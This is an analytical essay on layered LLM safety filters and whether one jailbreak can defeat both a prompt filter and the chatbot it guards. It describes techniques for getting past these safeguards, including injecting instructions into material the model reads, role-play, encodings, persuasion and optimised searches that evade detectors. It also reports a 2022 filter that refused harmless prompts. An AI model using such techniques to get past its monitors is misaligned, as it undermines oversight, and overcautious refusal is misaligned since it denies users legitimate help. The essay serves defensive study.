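# Whether a Prompt Filter That Has Seen the Primary Model's Instructions Can Be Jailbroken in the Same Way

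## Putting a second language model in front of the first

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer one to the public as a chatbot train it to refuse certain requests, but people regularly find wordings that get the answer anyway. One common defence is to put a second language model, the filter, in front of the chatbot, which is called the primary model. The filter judges each prompt first, and only prompts that pass reach the primary model. The question is whether one prompt can defeat both models, and what difference it makes if the filter has seen the primary model's instructions.

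A filter that has seen the primary model's instructions can be jailbroken in the same way as the primary model. Both models receive their instructions and the user's words as a single run of text, and neither has a built-in way to separate them, so a user can steer the filter through the same weakness. The prompt must still draw a favourable verdict from the filter and a harmful answer from the primary model, and success at one does not guarantee the other. How often a prompt manages both depends on whether the models share weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training or instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that detection models "may have correlated failures" with the models they watch. Showing the filter the primary model's instructions may help it judge prompts by telling it what the chatbot is for, but does not remove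 the weakness the two models share.

### One stream of text

The operator of a chatbot usually writes instructions covering its purpose, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. These instructions, called the system prompt, come before the conversation. OpenAI documents how this works for its gpt-oss models in a guide to the harmony format. Every message has a role, such as "developer" for the operator's instructions or "user" for what the person typed, and other roles cover general settings, the model's own output and the results of tools. Software joins the messages, adds special markers to show where each one starts and ends and which role it has, and converts the result into a list of numbers, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In one of the guide's examples, the operator tells the model to always respond in riddles, and the user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The model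 receives both in the same list and continues it. OpenAI (2024) described the same conversion for an earlier format.

The guide also ranks the operator's instructions above the user's when the two conflict. A model follows that ranking only as far as its training has taught it to, and no separate mechanism enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed that with queries that keep the typed entry separate from the command, so that the database can never execute it. A language model can't make that separation, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". David C concludes that developers may never fully fix the problem in language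 models, and that they should work on making it less likely and less harmful.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its training or instructions forbid. NIST groups hand-written jailbreaks into two broad families. The first pits the model's training to follow instructions against its safety training. The second puts the request in a form the model can understand but its safety training did not cover.

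Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people keep confusing the two terms. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model is supposed to process. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate has put hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve it. (NIST also counts some instructions typed by the user as "direct" prompt injection.) The two attacks overlap when there is a filter model, because the primary model receives the user's prompt as a request to answer, while the filter receives it as material to assess. If the filter obeys instructions in the prompt, that is prompt injection, even if the same words jailbreak the primary model.

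### The path of one prompt

A user sends a prompt. The filter reads it and returns "allow" or "block". On "block" the user gets an error message or a stock refusal and the primary model never runs; on "allow" the prompt goes through and the primary model answers or refuses as its own training dictates. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such filters, write the condition for a successful attack as a conjunction:

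filter(P) = allow, and judge(R) = harmful,

where P is the prompt and R the primary model's response to it. Both halves must hold. A prompt that fools the filter and then meets a refusal has achieved nothing, and so has one that would have worked on the primary model but never reached it.

Researchers report two easily confused numbers for attacks. The pass rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that the filter lets through. The attack success rate is the share that get through and also obtain a harmful answer. If the filter allows 20 of 100 jailbreak prompts, and the primary model refuses 14 of those and gives harmful answers to the other 6, the pass rate is 20% and the attack success rate is 6%. A mediocre filter in front of a cautious model can therefore have a low attack success rate, so it helps that papers such as *SelfGrader* (2026), on a recent detector, give both figures. They also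 give the share of harmless prompts that the filter wrongly blocks, known as false refusals. Without that figure the other two mean little, because a filter that blocks every prompt scores 0% on both.

Besides filters that read the prompt beforehand, Wang and colleagues describe filters that work while the primary model is computing and filters that check the finished reply. Checking the prompt first saves computation because a blocked prompt needs no further processing, but it can miss a prompt that looks innocent and whose harm appears only in the answer. Checking the reply catches some of those, but the filter has to wait until the reply is finished.

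### What the filter consists of

The easiest filter to set up is a general language model with instructions to assess prompts. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) lists general models used this way, with no extra training, as one class of detector. They are flexible and can explain their verdicts. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of models that grade the safety of other models' answers, describes such judges as sensitive to prompting, their own biases and adversarial framing. It also cites work in which researchers changed only the judging model's instructions and found that the reported rate of harmful responses changed. Any test of a prompted filter is therefore also a test of the exact wording of its instructions.

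Developers make a trained filter by adjusting a model's weights on labelled examples until it sorts prompts, or whole exchanges, into allowed and forbidden. Llama Guard, a well-known example, classifies text against a list of safety categories. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic fine-tuned filters from Claude Haiku, the company's small commercial model, on synthetic examples generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main design first checks the prompt alone, then checks each stretch of the reply together with the prompt as the reply appears. A filter like this returns a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which the system refuses. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless prompts.

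An activation probe is much smaller than either and does not read text at all. While the primary model processes an exchange it computes long lists of internal numbers, its activations, and the probe is a simple formula applied to them. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues start from, the probability that an exchange is harmful, judged at token t, is

p = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ stands for the activations at that token, W and b are numbers learned from labelled exchanges, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They then average the scores over a window of neighbouring tokens during training, since otherwise one odd token could condemn a harmless conversation. The probe costs almost nothing to run, because the primary model has already done the computing. It does need access to the model's internals, which rules it out for anyone who only rents a model over the internet.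 Nobody can address a probe in words, as one can a prompted filter. On the other hand everything it receives has passed through the primary model first.

Large deployments combine these parts. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, where a probe and a trained filter decide together. When they ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% refusal rate Anthropic had reported for its earlier system.

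### The proposal of December 2022

The idea of using one chatbot to guard another reached a wide audience days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when users were already publishing ways around its safeguards. On 6 December 2022, in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman proposed that "a second and fully separate LLM" should evaluate every prompt before ChatGPT received it. The idea and design were Gorman's. They published the proposal on the blog of Aligned AI, a company they had founded together, and on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic.

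The second model in their tests was ChatGPT. It had the same weights and training as the model it filtered for, but ran in a separate conversation with its own instructions. The instructions cast it as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI and for expecting every system to be attacked, as a security engineer would. They stated that the prompts would go to a superintelligent AI chatbot and that a team of malicious hackers had written some of them. The user's prompt came next, followed by a request to answer yes or no and explain the decision step by step.

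In Armstrong and Gorman's design, the evaluator receives each prompt first. If it responds "no", the user gets an error message; if it responds "yes", the prompt goes on to ChatGPT. They also suggested, but did not test, adding an evaluator for the evaluator to catch attempts to hack the first one. Because the extra layer would use the same model to read the same attacker's text, it is unclear how much protection it would add, and every layer with a veto can only increase the number of harmless prompts the system refuses. It would also add to the cost of each query, which one reader guessed would roughly double with even a single evaluator.

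The post prints nine test prompts with the filter's responses. Three asked for help with ordinary crimes (burglary, tax fraud, making drugs), framed as play or fiction, and the filter refused them all. It also refused a request for a rogue AI's plans and two fictional scenes that hinted at a scheming AI. When Armstrong and Gorman removed every hint of misbehaviour from the scene, the filter allowed it, and they agreed with the filter that nothing in it was malicious, "so far, at least". The filter also allowed a question about the time of day. The ninth prompt asked ChatGPT to imitate a computer terminal, which users had been doing for fun, and the filter refused it. Armstrong and Gorman called its explanation surprisingly good, but a commenter thought the refusal was plainly wrong because an imaginary terminal gives nobody access to anything.

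They reported that the method "eliminates jailbreaking" in these and their other tests to date. They also said that limited access to ChatGPT had kept them from testing the method thoroughly, and they invited readers to break it. The nine examples are modest evidence. They show only the filter's verdicts, not the replies ChatGPT would have given to the same prompts, so they bear on the pass rate but don't directly measure attack success. The attacks were also chosen by the people who wrote the filter.

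They put the chance that somebody would break this exact version of the filter within a week at 95%, and readers did break it in the comments. They gave variants a 70% chance of being useful for the safety of AI below superintelligence, and a 40% chance of being useful for superintelligent AI. They were optimistic because a filter made from a language model should improve as language models do. One commenter countered that a really faithful imitation of Yudkowsky would find the whole arrangement unsafe and refuse to take part. Another asked what counted as a variant, because he would put the chance for superintelligent AI at "basically zero" if the term meant a model checking its own inputs. Armstrong replied that he had meant the term broadly, to cover a smart AI overseeing another, so the 40% is barely a forecast about prompt filters.

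Some of the criticism concerned how the filter was built. Robert Miles, a commenter on the LessWrong copy, asked why the filter had to answer before it reasoned. A language model writes in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it, and Armstrong agreed that the order should be reversed. Other readers suggested dropping the explanation and comparing the model's probability for the word "yes" with a threshold, much as trained filters do with their scores. Armstrong and Gorman had noted in a footnote that the first precaution in practice is to make sure the model cannot confuse the user's prompt with the text that gives it its goal. They later added that a developer might have to retrain the model for this, and that random strings around the prompt could serve in the meantime. Beth Barnes, who tried several attacks on the filter, doubted that such separators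 would work against long prompts. David C's argument three years later gives a general reason for her doubt.

### What it refused, and what it had not seen

The more immediate problem was that the filter refused harmless prompts. A commenter with the username Unnamed tried four, each in a fresh conversation: *Beowulf* retold as a television theme song, a Cookie Monster story in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, an explanation of anthropic reasoning, and ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday. The filter refused all four. Another commenter, Julian Bradshaw, asked for help turning two bland sentences about a job offer into a metaphor, and the filter refused on the ground that hackers might misuse the metaphor. These few trials, chosen by people who were curious or sceptical, don't establish how often the filter refuses harmless prompts. They do make the seven refusals in the original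 post weaker evidence that the filter works, since a filter this quick to refuse would have refused most of those prompts anyway. Barnes argued that if OpenAI had wanted more caution and less usefulness, it could have moved the threshold on its existing classifier.

Platinuman, a commenter who had looked at the traffic between the browser and OpenAI's servers, reported that ChatGPT always sent a request to a separate moderation model first. Gorman had not known this, and found it fascinating given how often the safeguards had failed that week. But the moderation model had a different job from the prompt filter. It is a classifier trained to detect categories of objectionable content, and a prompt can be a jailbreak without containing any. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, a 2026 paper on chatbots for medical education,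 notes that generic moderation filters may still miss the subtler strategies of jailbreak prompts. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which proposes a small local filter, lists blocking benign content among the common failures of existing filters.

The 2022 filter refused too many prompts partly because of its instructions. Patrick Leask, who experimented with the wording, thought that the model gave the hackers too much weight. Its refusals became more specific once he added a reminder that many users are honest. Bradshaw replaced Yudkowsky with "an AI researcher" and stopped asking for an explanation. His version still refused every malicious example in the post and accepted the few harmless ones he tried. A third commenter remarked that the real Yudkowsky would advise against sending a superintelligence any message, so the filter had followed its instructions correctly when it rejected the birthday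 party prompt.

Armstrong and Gorman's filter had its own instructions and never saw those of the primary model, ChatGPT. It relied on a made-up description of ChatGPT as a superintelligence, which it could not check and which left out what OpenAI wanted the chatbot to do and refuse. A commenter called Medo came a little closer to supplying that information with a filter that checked both prompts and replies and could refer hard cases to a human. Its instructions described the primary model as a general assistant for the public, whose users might be of any age, but this description was also written for the filter. The title question concerns a filter that receives the primary model's actual instructions.

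## What it means for both models to be jailbroken in the same way

"In the same way" can mean that the same text defeats both models, that the same type of technique works on both with different texts, or that the same harmful requests can get past both, even with different texts and techniques. The whole system fails only when one text defeats both models, because the filter and the primary model receive the same prompt. A shared technique or request matters because it makes such a text easier to find.

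Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never reveal how a detective novel ends, with a filter that blocks prompts asking for endings. A customer who wants to know who did it in *The Locked Pantry* writes two role-play prompts. One passes the filter, but the chatbot refuses to answer it. The other would get the ending out of the chatbot, but the filter blocks it. Role-play can therefore jailbreak each model, even though neither prompt jailbreaks both.

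Now suppose the filter blocks every English role-play but passes a plain question in Welsh, because it reads Welsh badly. The chatbot refuses the Welsh question but would still answer the English role-play. The same request can get past each model, but with different techniques and texts. If the customer then writes his role-play in Welsh, one text may get past both models, because the filter misreads the Welsh and the chatbot goes along with the role-play. The trick may still fail for another novel if the filter recognises its title.

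Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured a similar separation in models that answer requests. They took small models from 75 pretraining runs (the long first stage of training, on general text) and gave each the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. They recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For two models from the same pretraining run, these rates correlated at 0.984 across prompts. The correlation was 0.811 for two models with the same data but separate pretraining runs, and 0.779 when the data also differed. Models with the same data and safety training can therefore fail to refuse noticeably different jailbreak prompts.

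About a third of the prompts combined one of 91 jailbreak templates with one of 300 harmful requests. This let Chang and colleagues estimate how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, and subtract both effects. Subtracting them raised the difference in correlation between same-run pairs and separate-run pairs from 0.21 to 0.53. Much of the agreement between separate runs had come from templates that were generally strong and requests that were generally hard to refuse, and less from the exact text. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of same-run pairs, but only 27% of separate-run pairs. None of these models acted as a filter, so the figures don't carry over directly to a filter and a primary model.

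### How a filter fails

The primary model fails when it answers a prompt it should refuse, but a filter can fail without producing anything harmful, just by returning "allowed" for a prompt it should block.

A filter can wrongly pass a prompt because it obeys text in the prompt, which is prompt injection. It can also try to assess the prompt and misjudge it, because the prompt hides its purpose, is written in a form the filter reads poorly, or includes a justification the filter accepts. These two failures can overlap, since a false statement about a prompt's purpose can work partly as an order and partly as evidence.

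A prompted filter faces both problems. The filter in *MAS-Guard* (2026), a filtering system for AI agents, for example, receives a fixed instruction and the user's latest message, and returns ALLOW or BLOCK with a short reason. Following the instruction, it checks, among other things, whether the message is an attempt to manipulate how the assistant ranks instructions. The filter therefore has a description of the attack, but that description is only text in the same stream as the attacker's text.

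A trained filter that returns only a score is mainly at risk of misjudging text. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters, gives each text a safety score, and *RAISED* (2026) treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of an attack. The classifier has no written instructions to override and no free text to redirect, so an attacker has to change whatever the score depends on. Misjudgement alone can still be a serious problem. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of Prompt Guard on long documents containing hidden instructions. The older version missed between 37% and 98% of the attacks, depending on the kind of document. The newer one missed almost none, but it also flagged between 41% and 95% of the clean documents.

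Some trained filters are harder to categorize. Wang and colleagues group Llama Guard with the filters that rely on a language model's own inference ability. A filter that writes out its verdict may sometimes answer a prompt instead of classifying it.

An activation probe can't follow instructions, but it is likely to miss a harmful request if the primary model's activations represent that request as harmless. The activations often do distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes a small network trained on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The network scored 0.98 at separating harmful from harmless prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, even though many of the prompts used adversarial framing. The prompts came from a fixed collection,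 so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

### The argument for a shared weakness

The case for expecting one jailbreak to defeat both models has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Both models read the attacker's text.
2. The weakness that the text exploits belongs to the model and not to the task the model is doing.
3. Therefore one text can exploit the weakness in both.

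Both models read the text, if a probe counts as reading it through the primary model. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that the attention mechanism, by which tokens draw on one another, is the same for instructions and data. A model can still learn to tell them apart partly. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B for 300 texts from instructions and 300 from users. The two groups differed most at layer 8, and the difference then shrank steadily towards the last layers, which determine the output. This is one measure on one fairly small model, but it fits the view that models represent the difference internally without reliably acting on it.

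However, the two models receive different inputs even when they read the same words from the user. The filter receives those words as material to assess, after its own instructions and often before a question. A jailbreak should still work on the filter if the weakness belongs to the model and not to its task, but that is much less certain.

### Which causes survive when the model only gives a verdict

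*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks, which correspond to the two families that NIST lists. The first, "competing objectives", is a conflict between safety and a model's other training aims, such as continuing text plausibly. The second, "mismatched generalisation", refers to gaps in what safety training covers, which they attribute to pretraining on far more kinds of text.

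*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* reports tests of 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all since replaced by newer models. On 317 harmful requests that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly, at least one of the three strongest methods succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude. Claude refused every role-play attack in the smaller test set, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other methods still worked on it.

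Their account concerned models that answer prompts. A chatbot becomes less helpful when it refuses, and competing objectives exploit that conflict. A filter has no such conflict when it returns "block", because blocking is one of the two things its instructions ask for. The conflict comes back mainly through prompt injection, when the prompt contains an instruction that the filter treats as its own. The filter's training to follow instructions then favors both that instruction and its original ones.

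Mismatched generalisation carries over to the filter more directly. If safety training left out some form of text, the model may also be bad at recognising harm in that form. Asking the filter explicitly whether a prompt is harmful might help, but not if the filter can't understand the prompt. When Wei and colleagues put requests into a common text encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, largely because it couldn't understand them; 91% of its responses were unclear. This made GPT-3.5 Turbo the safer chatbot for these prompts, but its failure to understand them would have made it a poor filter for GPT-4.

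Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity". They also argued that scale alone would not fix either cause of jailbreaks, because competing objectives come from what developers train for, and a larger model gains new abilities that safety training may not cover. Designers who aim for parity will tend to choose a filter that resembles the primary model, which makes the two more likely to share weaknesses.

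### Recognising harm and refusing it

A better test of the second premise is to keep the same model and change its task from answering to judging. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, came close to this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer. The states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and mainly by whether the model was going to refuse at the second.

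To score how harmful a request looked to the model, they compared its state h at the end of the request with the average state for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones:

s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless),

where each μ is an average state and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They averaged s over the model's layers. A positive result means that the request lies closer to the harmful ones.

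They then gave the models something like a filter's job. They followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". When they shifted the model's internal state in the direction associated with harmfulness, its answers for harmless requests began to change from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting it in the direction associated with refusal generally didn't change the answers. For harmful requests, suppressing the refusal direction didn't make the model call them harmless. A jailbreak that only suppresses refusal could therefore get a chatbot to answer a harmful request but fail to make the same model, used as a filter, call that request harmless.

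Some jailbreaks appear to suppress refusal without removing the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Optimised suffixes (strings of tokens found by computer search) and jailbreak templates reduced refusal signals, but in some cases the internal score still marked the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes changed the score itself, so the model classed a harmful request as harmless. *HARC* (2026) similarly hypothesises that certain jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

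Zhao and colleagues also turned the score into a probe, Latent Guard, and compared it with Llama Guard 3. For each of three models, they tested the filters on prompts that had already jailbroken that model, so every prompt that a filter missed had defeated both that filter and the model. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of prompts that each filter detected across the three models.

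| Type of jailbreak | Latent Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 91–100% | 98–100% |
| Persuasion | 42–75% | 0–18% |
| Template | 54–100% | 50–91% |

Both filters did worst on persuasion prompts overall. Llama Guard 3, a separate model, missed far more of them than a probe reading the model the prompts had just jailbroken. The same text can evidently mislead a separate model too, sometimes more easily.

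Role-play jailbreaks also show that a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) placed harmful requests inside four role-plays and tested four open models. The models refused 41–99% of the plain requests but at most about 10% of the same requests inside a role-play. For three of the models, the plain requests came with a short system message that the role-plays lacked, which may explain part of the drop. Chowdhury et al. also measured the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests in the three models where they could compare successful and failed attacks. When an attack succeeded, this difference kept 75–80% of its usual strength at the request but only 9–14% where the answer begins. When the model refused, the difference kept 26–30% of its strength at that point.

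The model might not have given the right verdict even if someone had asked for one. To find an internal difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it, Chowdhury and colleagues swapped parts of Llama 3.1 8B's computation between prompts that asked for one or the other. The swaps changed how often Llama complied with harmful requests. Swaps between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed this, so the researchers could not isolate a stable difference.

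*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) examines models that researchers had altered to comply with harmful requests without any jailbreak prompt. Models altered by reinforcement learning carried out the requests but, when asked, still rated them as serious violations of safety policy, much as the original models did. Those altered by fine-tuning on examples lost most of this judgement. So a model that complies with harmful requests can still judge them well, or can fail at both tasks, depending on what caused the failure.

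The second premise therefore holds for only some weaknesses. A model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear can affect it whether it is answering prompts or filtering them, and persuasion can make it worse at recognizing harm as well as less likely to refuse. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal but leaves the model able to recognize harm is much less useful against a filter.

### Whether one text can do both jobs

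Even when both models have a weakness, a single text has to exploit both for the system to fail. In December 2022, Beth Barnes posted several attacks in the comments on Aligned AI's proposed filter. Her first texts got the filter to answer "yes", but ChatGPT produced nothing dangerous when Rebecca Gorman passed them on to it. Gorman replied that the filter's verdict therefore appeared to be correct. This reading is generous, because the filter had reached its verdict by following the text. Still, the system had not failed, and Barnes said she hadn't been thinking about that part.

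Barnes then posted a text that passed the filter and also drew a harmful completion. She labelled the completion "raw gpt", so it doesn't show what ChatGPT would have written. Another commenter, Vitor, objected that the attack produced arbitrary unsafe text, whereas an attacker would want an answer to a particular request. Barnes replied with a version aimed at a chosen subject and quoted part of a harmful completion, but didn't name the model that produced it. The exchange makes it plausible that one text can steer both models, but it includes no confirmed jailbreak of the full system.

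The commenter ViktoriaMalyasova reported attempts that got past only one of the two models. One of her rewritten requests worked on ChatGPT but not on the filter. A later text passed the filter, but ChatGPT didn't produce the forbidden instructions because the task built into the text was too hard for it. She expected future models to manage the task, in which case a more capable primary model would make the system less safe.

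An attacker using an automated search can target both models from the start. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, did this against Attention Tracker, a detector that flags a document when a model's attention shifts from the operator's instruction to text in the document. Their search scored each candidate text on how well it evaded the detector and how likely the model was to give the response they wanted. Even when the search could change only a short linking passage, the detector missed 66% of the attacks on one set of tasks and all of them on the other, and every attack it missed also made the model obey.

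These tests were small, with 50 and 25 cases, and the injected tasks were ordinary benchmark questions. The search also needed access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that two defenses give protection just because a text written to get past one fails against the other.

### Marking the user's text as data

If a filter fails by obeying the prompt, an obvious remedy is to make clear which text is data, as Armstrong and Gorman hoped to do with random strings or retraining. Readers tried simpler marking at the time. After Aransentin got a text past the filter, Julian Bradshaw marked every line of it as quoted material, and the filter rejected it. Aransentin then found another text that worked. Marking also stopped one of ViktoriaMalyasova's attacks until she repaired it. Barnes thought her approach would work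 against basically any marking the model hadn't been trained on, and sometimes against marking it had.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that markers and role labels are useful but "do not create a hard security boundary". Training helps more. Jia and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune a model to follow the operator's instruction and ignore instructions in the data. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model carried out the attacker's task.

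On Jia and colleagues' main benchmark, a hand-written attack scored 0.52 against the original Llama 3 8B, 0.03 against the StruQ version and 0.06 against the SecAlign version. Optimised attacks scored 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign, and 1.00 and 0.46 once the researchers had adapted them to each defence. The defences also made the model less useful, lowering its score on ordinary tasks from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank the operator's instructions above others, stayed useful, but even the hand-written attack scored 0.68 against it.

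Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *LLMON* (2026) proposes markup that labels each instruction and piece of data. After fine-tuning on it, two small models picked the right instruction from several competing ones more than 83% of the time, while conventionally trained versions almost never did. However, ignoring a stray instruction is easier than resisting an attacker.

Liu and colleagues tested defences on long documents, such as research papers, CVs and email threads. In their strongest hand-written attack, the hidden text was worded as if it came from somebody in authority. With no defence, Llama 3.1 8B did what the attacker wanted in 94–100% of cases, depending on the kind of document, and delimiters only reduced this to 90–100%. Meta SecAlign 8B, a later model trained on the same principle as SecAlign, had allowed at most 1% of attacks to succeed on three benchmarks of short texts, but between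 40% and 100% succeeded on the long documents.

Liu and colleagues claim that result only for the 8-billion-parameter model, not the stronger 70-billion version. They also found that adding harmless text had an effect by itself, though they couldn't identify the mechanism. These results give some support to Barnes's doubt about separators in long prompts. Newer models are still vulnerable. With no added defence, GPT-5.6 followed the hidden text in 61% of cases on average, whereas it gave the attacker's preferred result in 8% of cases without any attack.

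*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that openness to unfamiliar instructions is also what makes language models useful, so restricting it limits what they can do. This should matter less for a filter, which has only one question to answer and never needs to do what the prompt asks. The primary model can't protect itself from jailbreaks in this way, because it is supposed to treat the user's words as a request. Better separation of instructions from data would therefore make it harder for one text to control both models, but a filter that treats every word of a prompt as data can still misjudge whether the request is harmful.

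## What independent protection means and how it is measured

A filter gives independent protection if the primary model is equally likely to fail on the jailbreak prompts the filter passes and on those it blocks. Suppose the filter passes 20 of 100 jailbreak prompts. If the primary model would give harmful answers to a larger share of those 20 than of the 80 blocked prompts, the two models' failures are correlated, and the filter protects less than its pass rate suggests.

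### The chance of a joint failure

Let p₁ be the filter's pass rate on a set of jailbreak prompts, and p₂ the share of those prompts that would get a harmful answer from the primary model with no filter in front of it. The share that defeats both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the failure correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this formula to layered defences against jailbreaks. When ρ is 0, only the product p₁p₂ remains. A positive ρ means that the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, and a negative one that each tends to catch what the other misses.

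If p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.10, the square root is 0.12. Independent failures give a joint failure rate of 0.02. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.06, for a total of 0.08. The rate can't exceed 0.10, because every prompt that defeats both models also defeats the primary model. It reaches 0.10 when ρ is about 0.67, the highest possible correlation in this example.

| Failure correlation | Share of prompts that defeat both | Share of successful jailbreaks that the filter stops | Expected attempts |
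|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 80% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 20% | 12.5 |
| about 0.67 | 0.10 | 0% | 10 |

The expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the joint failure rate. This assumes that attempts are independent, as if the attacker drew each prompt at random from the same large set. Real attackers revise their prompts based on the last result, so they may need fewer attempts, or more if they keep varying an idea that can't work.

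The table also shows that a second layer helps less as correlation rises. At ρ = 0.5, the filter still stops a fifth of the prompts that would have jailbroken the primary model. The benefit disappears only at the maximum correlation, where the filter passes every prompt that the primary model would answer.

A pass rate and an attack success rate aren't enough to work out ρ. In the earlier example of a filter that allowed 20 of 100 jailbreak prompts, the primary model answered 6 of those 20 harmfully. If it would also have answered 24 of the 80 blocked prompts harmfully, the two models fail independently, since both shares are 30%. If it would have refused all 80, the filter prevented no harmful answers. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to run the blocked prompts through the primary model.

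### Why failures overlap

Engineers met the same problem when they ran two versions of a program side by side in case one failed. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, complain that the word "independent" had been overused. Independent teams wrote independent versions, hoping they would fail independently, but only independent failure has a formal definition. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. In experiments the failures were strongly correlated, although the combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that engineers cannot assume independence and have to assess the actual dependence, which is hard. By the same reasoning, a filter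 from another company, on another computer and with its own instructions, may still fail on the same prompts as the primary model.

One cause of overlap is that some inputs are harder than others for any defence. Littlewood and Strigini express this for two intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of a break-in:

P(both fail) = Σ P(x)θ_A(x)θ_B(x) = Q_A·Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here P(x) is the chance that the next attack is x, and θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that detectors A and B miss it. Q_A and Q_B are their average miss rates. The covariance, cov, is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and it corresponds to the term with ρ in the formula above. The equation assumes that A and B miss any given attack independently. Their misses are still correlated across attacks because some attacks are harder to detect than others.

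Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose 20% of jailbreak prompts use persuasion. The filter passes 80% of these and 5% of the others, which averages out at 20%. The primary model would answer 30% of the persuasion prompts and 5% of the others, which averages out at 10%. Within each group the failures are independent. The joint failure rate is then

0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05,

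or two and a half times the 0.02 that the averages alone would predict. The two models needn't share any weights, instructions or training for this to happen.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack and picking a pair whose weaknesses differ. Each layer should be strongest against whatever is most likely to get through the others. The best filter for a given primary model may then be one that ranks second or third on its own.

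### Overlap among judges of an agent's actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured overlap between defences that check AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. It compared a set of 174 text-matching rules with four general language models that judged each action according to instructions, much as a prompted filter judges a prompt. The test set included 560 actions that the defences should have blocked.

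Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their failures were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of those two judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

Yang also converts a joint failure rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. For two layers, this is

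n = ln P_joint / ln √(p₁p₂).

In the worked example with ρ = 0.5, n is ln 0.08 / ln 0.141, or about 1.3, so the filter and the primary model together protect as well as 1.3 independent layers instead of 2. For Yang's pairs of judges, n was 1.2 to 1.4, and pairing judges from different companies helped little. Combining the rules with one judge gave 1.9 to 2.1. In both ranges, an action counts as missed if the judge referred it to a human instead of blocking it.

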